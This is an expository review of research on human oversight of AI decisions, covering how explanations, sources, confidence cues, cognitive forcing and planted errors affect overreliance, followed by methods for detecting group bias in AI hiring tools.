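To test explanations fairly, Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally good. In many earlier studies the AI was far better than the people, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their accuracy. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging beer reviews, judging book reviews, and answering logic questions from an American law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right.

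Everyone with AI help saw a recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, and others saw explanations of the two leading answers. For reviews, the explanations were highlighted words, chosen by LIME or by a person, and for logic questions they were short written arguments.

On all three tasks, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score were more accurate than either unaided people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, their accuracy was 89%, compared with 82% for unaided people and 84% for the AI. When people also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, accuracy was 88%, and explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any task. The experiment can't show how much the confidence score contributed, because every recommendation came with one.

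Explaining the recommended answer tended to make people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the average did not change. In signal-detection terms, the explanations lowered people's threshold for accepting the AI's answer but did not improve their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

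Book reviews were an exception, because explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy by 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most people working alone found those reviews easy, so the researchers suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. Participants found out after every case whether they had been right. Most overseers don't get that feedback, so they may not learn to rely on the AI less.

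The researchers also tried explaining only the recommended answer when the AI was confident, and also explaining its second choice when it wasn't. People then agreed less with the AI on doubtful cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Replacing the computer's highlights with ones chosen by a person made no significant difference either, so poor highlighting is unlikely to be the whole problem.

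### When an explanation makes an answer cheaper to verify

To explain these results, Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps with a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that most explanations instead describe how the system reached its answer. An explanation that helps with verification saves time for a real reader, though not for the ideal reader in the proof by Guo and colleagues.

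Suppose an AI has to decide whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. If it answers only "yes", a person checking the answer must either trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it also draws the route, the person can see in seconds whether the line crosses a wall. Computer science has many problems like this, with solutions that are slow to find but quick to check.

The theory implies that even a very poor AI can be useful if people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies images correctly 80% of the time alone, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they take its answer in those cases and do the rest themselves:

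0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

But this check can only confirm that a route exists. A drawn route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no route, and an AI that answers "no" has no route to draw. The check can also fail if the question changes slightly. If the maze has three exits and the AI has to name the nearest, a route to one exit doesn't show that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest routes to all three, though they did not test this.

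When the head-scan tool flags a bleed, it can mark the suspect region, and the radiologist can check that region for blood much faster than she could search the whole scan. When the tool reports a clear scan, it has nothing to mark, so she still has to search all the images. Marking regions therefore makes false alarms quicker to catch but doesn't help her find missed bleeds, which are the more dangerous error.

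Predictions about the future are even harder to verify. If a tool estimates that a patient will have a stroke within five years, no explanation can let a doctor verify it today. Fok and Weld make the same point about predicting whether someone will reoffend. They add that in such tasks it is unfair to count every AI error a person accepts as overreliance. Two loan applications can be identical, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults, so a bank officer who approves both or rejects both will be wrong about one. They would rather ask whether the officer relied on the AI or their own judgement, whichever was more likely to be right.

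When a language model cites a court decision in a legal argument, a lawyer can quickly verify that the case exists but can only partly verify that it supports the argument. A database search shows within a minute whether the case is real. Courts in several jurisdictions have penalised lawyers who submitted invented citations, and Blanchard and colleagues note that the courts treated these as failures of professional verification, not as excusable errors by a tool. If the case exists, the lawyer can read the passage to see whether it supports the point, which takes longer and needs some training. Finding out whether a later court overruled it takes another search. Even if the citation passes all these checks, the model may have missed the strongest case against the client.

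As evidence for the theory, Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from published experiments. In 24 of them, the explanations did not let people verify the answer. In 21 of those 24, the person and AI together did not outperform the better of the two alone. In the other three they did, but they also did so without explanations. In the remaining five tasks, the explanations did allow verification, and the person and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone every time.

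The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published. At least one of the five studies, which used a trivia game, is also open to dispute, because Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it as one in which the AI alone performed better. A stronger test would have people rate how checkable an explanation is before anyone measures its effect.

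### Sources and visible contradictions

A source is a document or passage that supports an answer. The system may have retrieved it before writing the answer, or looked for it afterwards. Unlike an attribution, it is outside the model and the overseer can read it.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched people use a language model to answer factual questions and noticed that explanations, contradictions within explanations, and sources affected whether people relied on it. They then tested all three in a controlled experiment with 308 participants. Here an explanation meant the supporting detail a model writes around its answer, not an account of its inner workings.

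Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues had also found. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Contradictions could also reduce reliance on wrong answers. If one sentence of an answer puts a river's length at 800 km and another compares it with "shorter rivers of 900 km", the reader can tell without looking anything up that at least one sentence is wrong. But this works only if the reader notices the contradiction, and a wrong answer may not contain one.

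It is unclear why sources helped. According to Warren and colleagues, participants in that experiment clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and the researchers had selected sources with correct, high-quality information. Some readers may have trusted an answer more just because it had a reputable link. Doing so would mislead them if a system attached reputable links to wrong answers.

Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach. Their 208 participants each assessed eight claims with help from a language model, which judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Two documents that the model had used were available on the same screen, with their publishers' names removed. Participants decided whether to use the model's verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation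 of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw no explanation.

| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |

The last column is calculated from the group averages, with "do more research" treated as a rejection. The three groups were almost equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The differences in how often they used wrong verdicts were not significant either, but the study was designed to detect medium-sized effects and could have missed a real difference of a few points.

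64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants reported basing 68% of their decisions on the documents, compared with 52% on the explanation. Among those who saw no explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Explanations therefore saved people some reading, apparently without making them accept many more errors.

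The study doesn't show that evidence reduces overreliance, because all participants had access to the documents. Even with that access, they used more than a third of the wrong verdicts. The setting also encouraged reading, since the documents were short, one click away and the main thing on the screen. Some participants judged sources by the text itself and took statistics as a sign of a good source, but a misleading document can easily include statistics.

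Having a source also doesn't guarantee that everything between it and the answer went well. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, built a tool for food scientists who question a language model linked to a database of facts from more than 155,000 papers. They distinguish three places where an answer can go wrong:

- The answer may not follow from the retrieved facts, for example because the model misread a relationship.
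- The system may have retrieved the wrong facts. When someone asked why spinach is good for gout, the program recognised "gout" but not "spinach", so it never searched for spinach.
- The database itself may be incomplete or contain errors from the automatic reading of papers.

An overseer who compares the answer with the cited facts catches only errors of the first kind. The user could find the missing spinach only by noticing that a table lacked a row. VArify shows the evidence before the answer and lets users correct the search and run it again. The researchers watched six people use it but did not measure how many errors those users caught. They found that users can't tell a fact is missing when it is absent from both the retrieved material and their own knowledge, a limit that better displays won't remove.

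### Wrong and unfaithful explanations

Sun distinguishes three qualities of an explanation that people often confuse. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its output, *plausible* if it makes sense to a reader, and *useful* if it helps the reader achieve their goal. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful, but readers can see only whether it is plausible.

Unfaithful explanations have several causes. LIME replaces the model with a simple formula that may fit badly, so it can highlight words that mattered little. Written rationales often come after the answer. In their multiple-choice experiments, Steyvers and colleagues first recorded which option the model favoured and then prompted it again to explain that option. They suspect that once the answer is in place, the model produces whatever text best fits it, which tends to be assertive. Training may add to this,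 because developers adjust language models using people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations.

Reading an explanation carefully only partly protects against accepting a wrong answer. For the logic questions in the study by Bansal and colleagues, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and at about the same length. A participant who closely followed the argument for a wrong option would have found reasons to accept it. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw the argument for its choice did worse than people who saw only its confidence. The flaw in such an argument is usually something it leaves out, so checking each sentence does not reveal it.

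An example from the study by Warren and colleagues shows how quotation can mislead. The claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, and the model correctly judged it false, with 31% certainty. The headline of one document denied that a professor had said this. The explanation of the model's uncertainty quoted the whole headline as evidence against the claim, then quoted the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" from the same headline as evidence for it. A reader who saw only the fragment would think the sources disagreed, although one click on the document would show that they didn't.

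Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness (how accurately it describes the way the answer was reached) matters less than whether the reader can verify the answer. If someone guesses the route through a maze and justifies it afterwards, the justification doesn't describe how they found the route, but it still shows that the route works. Conversely, a list of all the weights in a large statistical model is completely faithful, but nobody can use it to check an answer. Highlights in a film review can be faithful and still mislead. If the model relied on the praise at the start and not on the disappointed ending, the highlights accurately show what it relied on, but a hurried reader agrees with the wrong verdict.

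Unfaithful explanations do more damage over many decisions. Suppose a model detects lung disease partly from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. A faithful attribution would highlight the mark, but the model's written rationale always describes the lung tissue. A radiologist who checks the tissue may agree each time and come to trust the tool, and then be unprepared when it fails on scans from another machine.

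A bad explanation can also accompany a right answer. If the explanation highlights an irrelevant mark on a scan, the overseer may reject a correct diagnosis. An overseer who avoids that mistake still has to read the scan from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

### What each form lets an overseer verify

| Form | What the overseer can check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Over many cases, whether stated confidence matches accuracy | Whether this output is right |
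| Verbal hedge | The same, once someone has fixed what each phrase means | Whether this output is right |
| Feature attribution | Whether the system relied on something irrelevant | Whether relevant features justify this output |
| Similar examples | Whether earlier cases resemble this one | Whether a remaining difference matters |
| Counterfactual | Whether a change that flips the output ought to matter | Whether the output is right for the actual input |
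| Written rationale | Whether the stated facts and steps are correct | What it omits, and whether it describes the system's reasoning |
| Source | Whether it exists and supports the answer | Whether it is correct, and what the search missed |

Which form is worth showing depends on the errors an organisation most needs to catch. To catch an invented court case, a reader needs a link that opens at the relevant page. To catch a hiring tool that scores people by postcode, a reader needs attributions or counterfactuals, and a source would not help. For the missed bleed, a well-calibrated score is the most useful of the seven, because the radiologist can at least use it to decide which scans marked clear to search again. The score would have to be calibrated separately for patients who have had surgery, or she would search the wrong scans.

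## What makes overseers check instead of accept

A well-calibrated score can show a radiologist which scans marked clear to search again, but she still has to search them. Overseers often have evidence against an output available and never look at it, or they look at it and follow the output anyway.

### Following an aid that is wrong

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's performance on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point, which happened 100 times in just over an hour.

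For half of the students, an automated aid announced these events and named the button to press. The researchers told them the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right. The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions at six other points.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
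| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses, of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid did better overall. But they missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students who had no aid. They also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, although checking the gauges or the map would have shown that each one was wrong. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions.

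An *omission error* is missing an event because the tool did not flag it, and a *commission error* is following a wrong instruction from the tool. A radiologist makes an omission error when she signs off a scan without noticing a bleed that the tool missed, and a commission error when she orders treatment for a bleed that the tool wrongly flagged.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a trial of the same tendency in doctors, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations was optional, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. One group had the original recommendations,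 and the other had recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The group with the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with the errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

Automation bias may not account for the whole gap. The second group had sound advice on only three cases, so it would probably have scored lower even if its members had spotted and ignored every error. Nobody in the trial worked without advice, so the trial can't show whether the errors left physicians worse off than if they had worked alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the level reached without advice.

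### Why people stop checking

Attention fades during long monitoring. Bainbridge put the limit of attention at about half an hour for a display where almost nothing happens, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* warns that oversight can become monotonous, stressful and remote from the overseer's own expertise. But the students without an aid worked for just as long and missed almost none of the six events, so tiredness alone can't explain the difference between the groups. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors, and the correlation between that feeling and following wrong instructions was 0.66.

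People also find it hard to keep expecting rare errors, and this changes how they interpret warning signs. Suppose a warning sign is ten times as common in wrong outputs as in right ones. If 2% of outputs are wrong, an output with this sign has a 17% chance of being wrong. A reviewer who thinks only 0.5% are wrong would put the chance at 5% and might let the output through. This reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones as well as someone who knows the true error rate, but needs stronger evidence to reject an output. Underestimating errors doesn't explain the flight experiment, though. Students there overestimated the error rate, thinking the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, and still followed the wrong instructions.

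Overseers can come to trust a system as it proves right. In the experiment with 27 radiologists that the EDPS cites, the AI's suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall was due to them.

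In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that whether people checked a chatbot's answers depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, not on the answers. They asked 199 people six factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some always checked and others never did. People also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a friendly style.

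Under time pressure, each minute spent checking one output leaves a minute less for the rest of the queue. But overreliance can also occur without time pressure, as it did among the physicians in Pakistan, who had more than 12 minutes per case.

The last cause is the effort of checking. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to confirm independently.

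### What a check is worth

Several of these causes fit into one calculation. Checking an output pays when

error rate × chance of detection × loss > cost of the check

Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, a check catches 80% of errors, and each missed error costs £500. A check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × £500 = £8, so it is worth doing if it takes £5 of a reviewer's time. A reviewer who believes that only 0.5% of outputs are wrong will value the same check at £2 and skip it.

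A reviewer who checks only some outputs can come to believe, in good faith, that errors are rarer than they are. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the reviewer checks 310 at random, about six of those will be wrong, and the reviewer will find about five. Five known errors in 1,000 outputs looks like an error rate of 0.5%, when the true rate is 2%. The reviewer then has a reason to check less, will find fewer errors, and will believe the rate is lower still. An organisation can interrupt this cycle by auditing a random sample thoroughly and telling reviewers the result.

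The loss also has to matter to the reviewer. If a missed error costs a patient or an employer £500 but the reviewer nothing, the reviewer gains nothing from a three-minute check, whatever the error rate.

A check can also lead the reviewer to reject a correct output. If this happens to 1% of correct outputs and each mistaken rejection costs £100, a check is worth about £1 less on average.

Checking an output is worth much more when something has marked it as doubtful. Suppose a flag appears on 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. Then 114 of the 1,000 outputs are flagged, and 16 of those are wrong. Checking a flagged output is worth about £56, and checking an unflagged one is worth less than £2. At £5 a check, the organisation would do best to check only the flagged outputs and accept that the other four errors will get through.

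### The cost-benefit account and its experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to engage with a task or simply rely on the AI by roughly weighing effort against benefit, though not always consciously. Engaging means doing the task themselves or verifying the AI's answer. People rely on the AI when engaging seems to take more effort than it is worth. On this account, overreliance depends on the situation and isn't a fixed flaw in human thinking. Few people, for example, would send an automatic reply to an important email from their boss, because a mistake would do them too much harm.

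Like Fok and Weld, the researchers think explanations often fail because they don't make the AI's output easier to check. For example, checking an AI's calorie estimate for each ingredient in a photographed meal takes about as much effort as estimating the calories without the AI.

The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, using mazes like the one in Fok and Weld's example. Participants had to find which of four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also showed its path as an explanation, and this path crossed a wall whenever the suggested exit was wrong.

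- In the first study, the size of the maze varied. When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted more wrong answers on harder mazes. Highlighting the path made no difference on small and medium mazes, but on the largest ones, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance. The researchers had expected it to help on the medium mazes too.
- Two studies varied how hard the explanation was to check. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") take longer to follow than a highlighted path, and a path that changes colour after crossing a wall is easier still. The less effort an explanation required, the more overreliance fell.
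- When the researchers paid more for correct answers, people accepted fewer wrong ones.
- In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand, and on explanations for harder mazes.

In an exploratory analysis, people with highlighted paths were also more accurate overall on the largest mazes. In pilot tests, unaided people were about as accurate as the AI, so just rejecting more of its answers would have barely raised their accuracy. The highlighted paths therefore seem to have helped people tell the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

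These mazes are a favourable case because every wrong answer left a visible fault in the explanation, whereas a language model's argument for a wrong answer may contain none. The account also doesn't easily explain why some people never check even when checking is easy, as in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues and among the flight students, who had the gauges on the same screen. Vasconcelos and colleagues could reply that these people had little to gain. The students took part for course credit, and Yazan and colleagues paid 10p for each question answered, apparently whether or not the answer was right. The students were also busy with the joystick, so even a glance at the gauges took some attention away from it. These replies are reasonable, but they also show how easy it is to fit the account to a result afterwards. Better support comes from the experiments in which overreliance changed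 as predicted when the effort or the reward was changed.

### Making people think before they accept

*Cognitive forcing* is an interface step that makes people think before they can accept an output. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people online. In the first, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's and could then change it. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

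Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from about ten options, and chose a replacement. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two comparison groups saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, one of them with a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Another group worked alone. These are the results for picking out the ingredient:

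| | Alone | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, and its three versions did not differ significantly. But when the AI was wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people who never saw its suggestions.

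Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the gain on wrong suggestions must have come with a loss on right ones. The averages imply that people accepted about 72% of the right suggestions when they saw them immediately and about 67% with forcing. This gives a sensitivity (d') of roughly 0.2 without forcing and 0.5 with it, while the threshold for rejecting a suggestion (c) falls from about 0.5 to 0.2. Forcing therefore made people readier to reject suggestions. It may also have made them slightly better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but the averages are too imprecise to be sure.

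A 30-second wait adds more than eight hours to the review of 1,000 outputs. Participants found the forcing designs more complex but did not rate them significantly lower for trust or preference. People who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so these ratings are a poor guide to which design works.

The benefit was also uneven. On questions where the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. The overseers least inclined to check may therefore benefit least from forcing.

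Another way to discourage blind acceptance is to give advice that implies an answer without stating it, a format Blanchard and colleagues describe. Readers have to work out which answer the advice supports, so accepting it takes effort.

### Evidence without a recommendation

An interface can also leave out the recommendation and show the evidence for and against each option. For a head scan, it might list a bright area near the skull as evidence of a bleed, and the same bright area on last month's scan as evidence that nothing new has happened. With no recommendation to accept, the radiologist has to reach her own conclusion.

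In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, leaving out the recommendation avoided the shift in threshold but did not significantly change sensitivity. When Bansal and colleagues also explained the AI's second choice on doubtful cases, people agreed with the AI less but were not significantly more accurate. So far, these designs have changed how readily people follow an AI but have not clearly helped them recognise its errors.

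Hiding the AI's verdict may also discard much of what the AI has to offer if, for example, it is right 90% of the time and the person 70%. This design also requires the person to read about several options instead of one, and it works only where a person still makes the decision. If a system has already written a report or stopped a benefit payment, the overseer has to see that output to judge it.

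### Warnings, highlights and traffic lights

General warnings take almost no time and annoy few people, but Blanchard and colleagues found that they had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions reviewed. In one study from their review, drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

Skitka's report describes a similar result from a second flight experiment, with 144 students. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, but it made no difference. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not help either, nor did adding a second crew member to share the monitoring. Students followed fewer wrong instructions when the order to verify came with an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. They followed 2.59 of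 the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but missed just as many unannounced events.

This gives some support to the AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias, although the trained students still followed more than two in five wrong instructions. The report doesn't include the number of right instructions they rejected. But the gauges and the map always showed whether an instruction was right, so students who checked them more often would have become better at telling right instructions from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

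Highlighting the passages where a language model has low confidence gives readers a cue specific to each answer, unlike a disclaimer. Blanchard and colleagues list such highlighting among the cues that have changed people's behaviour, but think an organisation's chatbot is unlikely to show it. Highlights can help readers tell correct passages from incorrect ones only if the model tends to be less confident where it is wrong. Errors the model is confident about stay unmarked, and readers may give them less attention than they would without highlights.

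*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a cue about the answer as a whole. Seventy-two physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models and shown with a coloured traffic light. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

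The traffic light gave physicians information about each case, so it could have improved their sensitivity. But half of the recommendations were errors, so physicians may also score higher just by distrusting the AI more. The overall score can't separate these two effects, nor can it separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure. The other models may share ChatGPT's mistakes, in which case a wrong recommendation would get a green light.

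### Planted errors

To keep screeners looking, airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The screener learns afterwards that the image was a test. An organisation could do something similar by adding errors to some correct AI outputs before a reviewer sees them.

In the worked example, 20 planted errors would raise the error rate the reviewer encounters from 2% to about 4%. A reviewer who has come to expect almost no errors then has a reason to keep looking. If the organisation gives credit for each planted error found, the reviewer also benefits personally from checking.

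Expecting more errors should mainly make reviewers more willing to reject outputs, so they would catch more real errors but also reject more correct outputs. They should get better at telling errors from correct outputs only if the feedback teaches them what errors look like, and that depends on planted errors resembling real ones. An organisation can plant only the kinds of error it knows about, so reviewers may learn to look for those and overlook others.

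Planted errors also let an organisation measure what share of errors a reviewer catches, because it knows in advance which outputs are wrong. With 50 planted errors, a measured rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who barely checks, but not to rank two good reviewers.

Planting errors to test reviewers takes up their time, and they may resent it or start looking for signs of a test instead of signs of an error. The organisation also has to withdraw every planted error that a reviewer misses, or it will send a wrong dose or a false refusal to a real person.

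### Which measures show better checking

How often people agree with an AI can't show whether any of these designs worked. Consider two reviewers who each see 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong:

| | Reviewer C | Reviewer D |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 50) | 40 | 5 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 950) | 60 | 95 |
| Agreement with the AI | 90% | 90% |
| d' | 2.4 | 0 |

Reviewers C and D have the same agreement rate, but C catches most of the errors and D's rejections are no better than random. A design that led D to reject the same outputs as C would leave that rate unchanged, whereas doubling D's random rejections would lower it and look like progress.

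Questionnaires about trust don't reliably show whether overseers check a system's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people can trust a system a great deal without assessing its advice, and can rely on one they distrust. They reviewed 22 experiments that used objective measures of *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. They classed the effect of the interventions as positive in seven studies, negative in five, and absent or not explicit in six.

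If people answer before and after seeing the AI's advice, researchers can calculate how often they switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Suppose someone switches in 30 of the 40 cases where only the AI was right (75%) and keeps their own answer in 6 of the 20 cases where only they were right (30%). If a new design lowers the first share to 60% and raises the second to 45%, the person may just have become more stubborn. If the first share stays at 75% and the second rises to 45%, the person has become better at telling good advice from bad.

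Researchers collecting these measures have to ask people for their own answers first, which is one of the forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested. Twenty of the 22 experiments used a protocol with successive steps, so they may underestimate overreliance in workplaces where the overseer sees the AI's output straight away. In such workplaces, an organisation can measure hit rates and false-alarm rates without asking for a first answer, by planting errors or auditing accepted and rejected outputs.

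### Do trained overseers behave differently?

Much of this evidence comes from students and paid volunteers, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. A radiologist might check more carefully than someone paid $2.50 to look at photographs of meals, because she has years of training, a professional reputation and a patient to think about.

Expertise seems to help. When the AI was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment kept more than twice as much of their accuracy as the inexperienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, found much less automation bias at the higher of two training levels (odds ratio 0.09). That estimate comes from only 20 residents, who judged written cases instead of images.

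But expertise doesn't eliminate overreliance. Very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, and the physicians in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite their training. Experiments with lay people are therefore a fair guide to what causes overreliance, but they don't reliably show how much of it to expect from professionals.

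Results from real clinics may differ. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. The classifier did little better than chance, which suggests that the doctors did not copy what the chatbot wrote, but similar notes don't show that they would have caught its errors.

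Experiments also expose people to far more errors than most workplaces do. The AI was wrong on 20% of the mazes, 25% of the meals and 30% of the later mammograms. The physicians in Pakistan who received flawed advice got it on half of their cases. Professionals have more to lose from a missed error at work than in an experiment, which should make them check more. But if their system is wrong only 2% of the time, they will get far fewer reminders that it can fail.

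## Detecting bias that no single case shows

An overseer can check every output carefully and still miss that a system treats one group worse than another. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 30% of male applicants and 20% of equally qualified female applicants. A recruiter reviewing the rejected women's files finds a short work history in one and a missing certificate in another. Most applicants have some weakness, and the tool rejects most of the men too, so each rejection looks reasonable. The unfairness is a difference between two rates, which the recruiter can't see in any one file.

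### How many cases it takes

The number of applicants needed from each group to detect such a difference is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the true rates are equal. The 0.84 gives a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For rates of 30% and 20%:

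n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

A recruiter who reviews 20 men and 20 women a month would need more than 14 months to see that many. In a typical month, the tool shortlists six of the men and four of the women. But in about three months out of ten, it shortlists at least as many women as men by chance, so the recruiter will keep getting conflicting impressions.

Smaller gaps are much harder to detect. Detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 25% takes about 1,250 applicants per group. More applicants are also needed when one group is small. If only one applicant in ten belongs to the group with the 20% rate, the total rises from 580 to about 1,440.

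### Rates by group

Someone therefore has to count outcomes across many cases and report the results. The simplest figure is a group's selection rate, the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. The *disparate impact* ratio divides the lower group's rate by the higher group's. In the example it is 0.67, below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold that US employment regulators use as a rule of thumb.

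Calculating error rates requires more data, because someone has to establish who was qualified. The false rejection rate is the share of qualified people the tool rejects, and the false acceptance rate is the share of unqualified people it accepts. A tool satisfies *equalized odds* if both rates are the same for every group.

Equal selection rates and equal error rates can conflict. If 40 of 100 applicants in one group are qualified and 20 of 100 in another, a tool that makes no errors selects 40 from the first group and 20 from the second. Its error rates are equal, but its disparate impact ratio (the lower selection rate divided by the higher) is 0.5. An organisation has to decide which measure matters for its purpose before it can say whether the tool is fair.

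Error rates can also hide bias if the outcome used to compute them is biased. *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* describes a finding by Obermeyer and colleagues about an algorithm that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. The algorithm predicted health care costs as a substitute for illness. When researchers compared patients with the same risk score, they found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, so the algorithm was less likely to identify them as needing help. An overseer who only compared predicted with actual costs could have found nothing wrong.

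Even a large and certain gap doesn't settle whether the system discriminates under the law. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that an overseer who must protect job candidates' fundamental rights is not bound by the provider's statistical measure of fairness and must consider EU non-discrimination law instead. That law has so far relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. Overseers therefore need to know the circumstances behind the rates as well as the rates.

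### Pairs and stand-in features

An auditor can also run the same case twice, changing only the protected trait. For example, they might take 200 CVs, give each one a man's name and then a woman's name, and record which versions the tool shortlists. Most pairs will get the same result twice and can be set aside. Suppose the tool shortlists only the man's version in 14 pairs and only the woman's in four. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The gap is 10 in 200, or five percentage points. Reliably detecting a gap that size among real applicants would take well over a thousand people per group. Pairs require far fewer cases because both versions have identical qualifications.

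If an auditor changes only the name on a CV, other details may still reveal the applicant's sex, such as a career break or a women's football team. The auditor can instead compare real men and women with similar qualifications, but then has to decide which qualifications to match. Matching on salary history, for instance, would hide the effects of unequal pay.

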